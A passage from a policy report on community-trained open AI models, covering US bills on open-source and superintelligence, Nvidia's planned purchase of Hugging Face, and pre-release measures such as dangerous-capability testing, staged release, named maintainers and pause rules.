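A bill in Congress would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). By contrast, a draft Senate bill would let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI firms, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The congressional report that Uren describes, released in November, recommends that the United States build up its own open-weight models. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and it is not yet clear what they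 will do.

### Calls for a slowdown

In autumn 2026, heads of leading AI companies publicly discussed how fast AI should develop. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that six of them signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September that relies largely on internal and external auditors. A much stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily halt work on certain advanced models. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that a new department could order dangerous systems taken offline or made inoperative, and that "unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly break the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill remains in committee.

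Any agreement to slow down is easier to reach among a few companies than among thousands of volunteers, and a community without a company would have nobody to sign it. At their present size, community runs could not undermine such an agreement. If frontier companies froze the size of their training runs, and runs over the internet kept growing 20-fold a year from about a five-thousandth of that size, they would catch up in just under three years. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last. Chinese companies that publish the weights of models only a few months behind the frontier are a much more immediate problem, since none of them signed the accord.

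### Hugging Face and its sale to Nvidia

Most people get open language models from Hugging Face, which hosts Covenant-72B and was one of INTELLECT-1's sponsors. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. According to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), more than 18 million people use the platform to share over three million models.

A hosting site can ask for documentation before it accepts a model, limit who may download it, or remove it. These powers matter most in the first hours after release, because removing a model does not affect copies already downloaded. Governments may still look to hosts when they cannot reach a developer. Lawfare describes moves to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. If a host were liable for everything it offered, a model from an anonymous community would be among the first it refused,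 because nobody could vouch for the model or share the liability.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promises that if Nvidia buys Hugging Face, the site will stay open to every model builder and will not require Nvidia's chips. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Critics quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) say Nvidia could keep its promise and still make models on the site run fastest on its own hardware. In early December, the companies still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

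For community language models, the deal would put the main source of chips and the main distributor under one owner. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both ran on Nvidia hardware, so a project that wants to reduce the concentration of power would depend on Nvidia for both chips and distribution. KataGo and Lc0 are less exposed because they distribute networks from their own servers, although Lc0's storage failure shows that self-hosting has risks too.

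### What a community could do before release

Projects can reduce some of these risks with evaluation, staged release, named maintainers and written decision rules. The game projects have tried versions of most of these measures, but their aim was to improve playing strength rather than safety.

Evaluation would mean testing for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, as well as the knowledge and reasoning that the usual benchmarks measure. If every contributor has a copy of the model, organisers have to test intermediate versions during training, because a test at the end comes too late to prevent a leak. They could save effort by comparing the planned model with existing open models. A model as far behind the frontier as Covenant-72B needs much less testing than one near it.

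Staged release means widening access step by step. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing larger versions over nine months while it watched for misuse. A community could offer its model through a website first and publish the weights later, but this works only if contributors don't already have the weights or have agreed to keep them private. Prime Intellect approved every participant in INTELLECT-1 and could have asked for such an agreement. In a permissionless run, organisers would have to rely on a design like Pluralis's, which is meant to keep contributors from obtaining the full weights.

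Named maintainers give users and authorities someone to contact when they find a fault. David Wu has filled this role at KataGo since the project began, and the project collects bug reports and publishes warnings. KataGo, Lc0 and SAI also require contributors to have accounts, which helps the projects trace bad data. Named maintainers can be held legally responsible, so some organisers may prefer to remain anonymous unless an association or foundation takes on the role.

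Projects can write rules in advance for what would stop a run or a release. Leela Zero's gating was one such rule, as was the stopping point that Pasqualini and colleagues set before their run. When progress on Covenant-72B stalled, by contrast, the organisers changed the training method themselves partway through the run. A rule for a language model would specify which test results pause training, who can order the pause and what evidence would lift it. Someone must control the server to enforce any such rule, so projects that remove central control also lose the means to pause.

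BigScience, an open collaboration of about a thousand researchers coordinated by Hugging Face, came closest to a full set of such rules. Before it released the language model BLOOM in 2022, it wrote an ethical charter and a licence that forbids certain harmful uses. Its members contributed work rather than computers, and BLOOM trained on a French public supercomputer. This kept the weights in one place until the group had agreed on the terms, which training on volunteers' machines could not have guaranteed.
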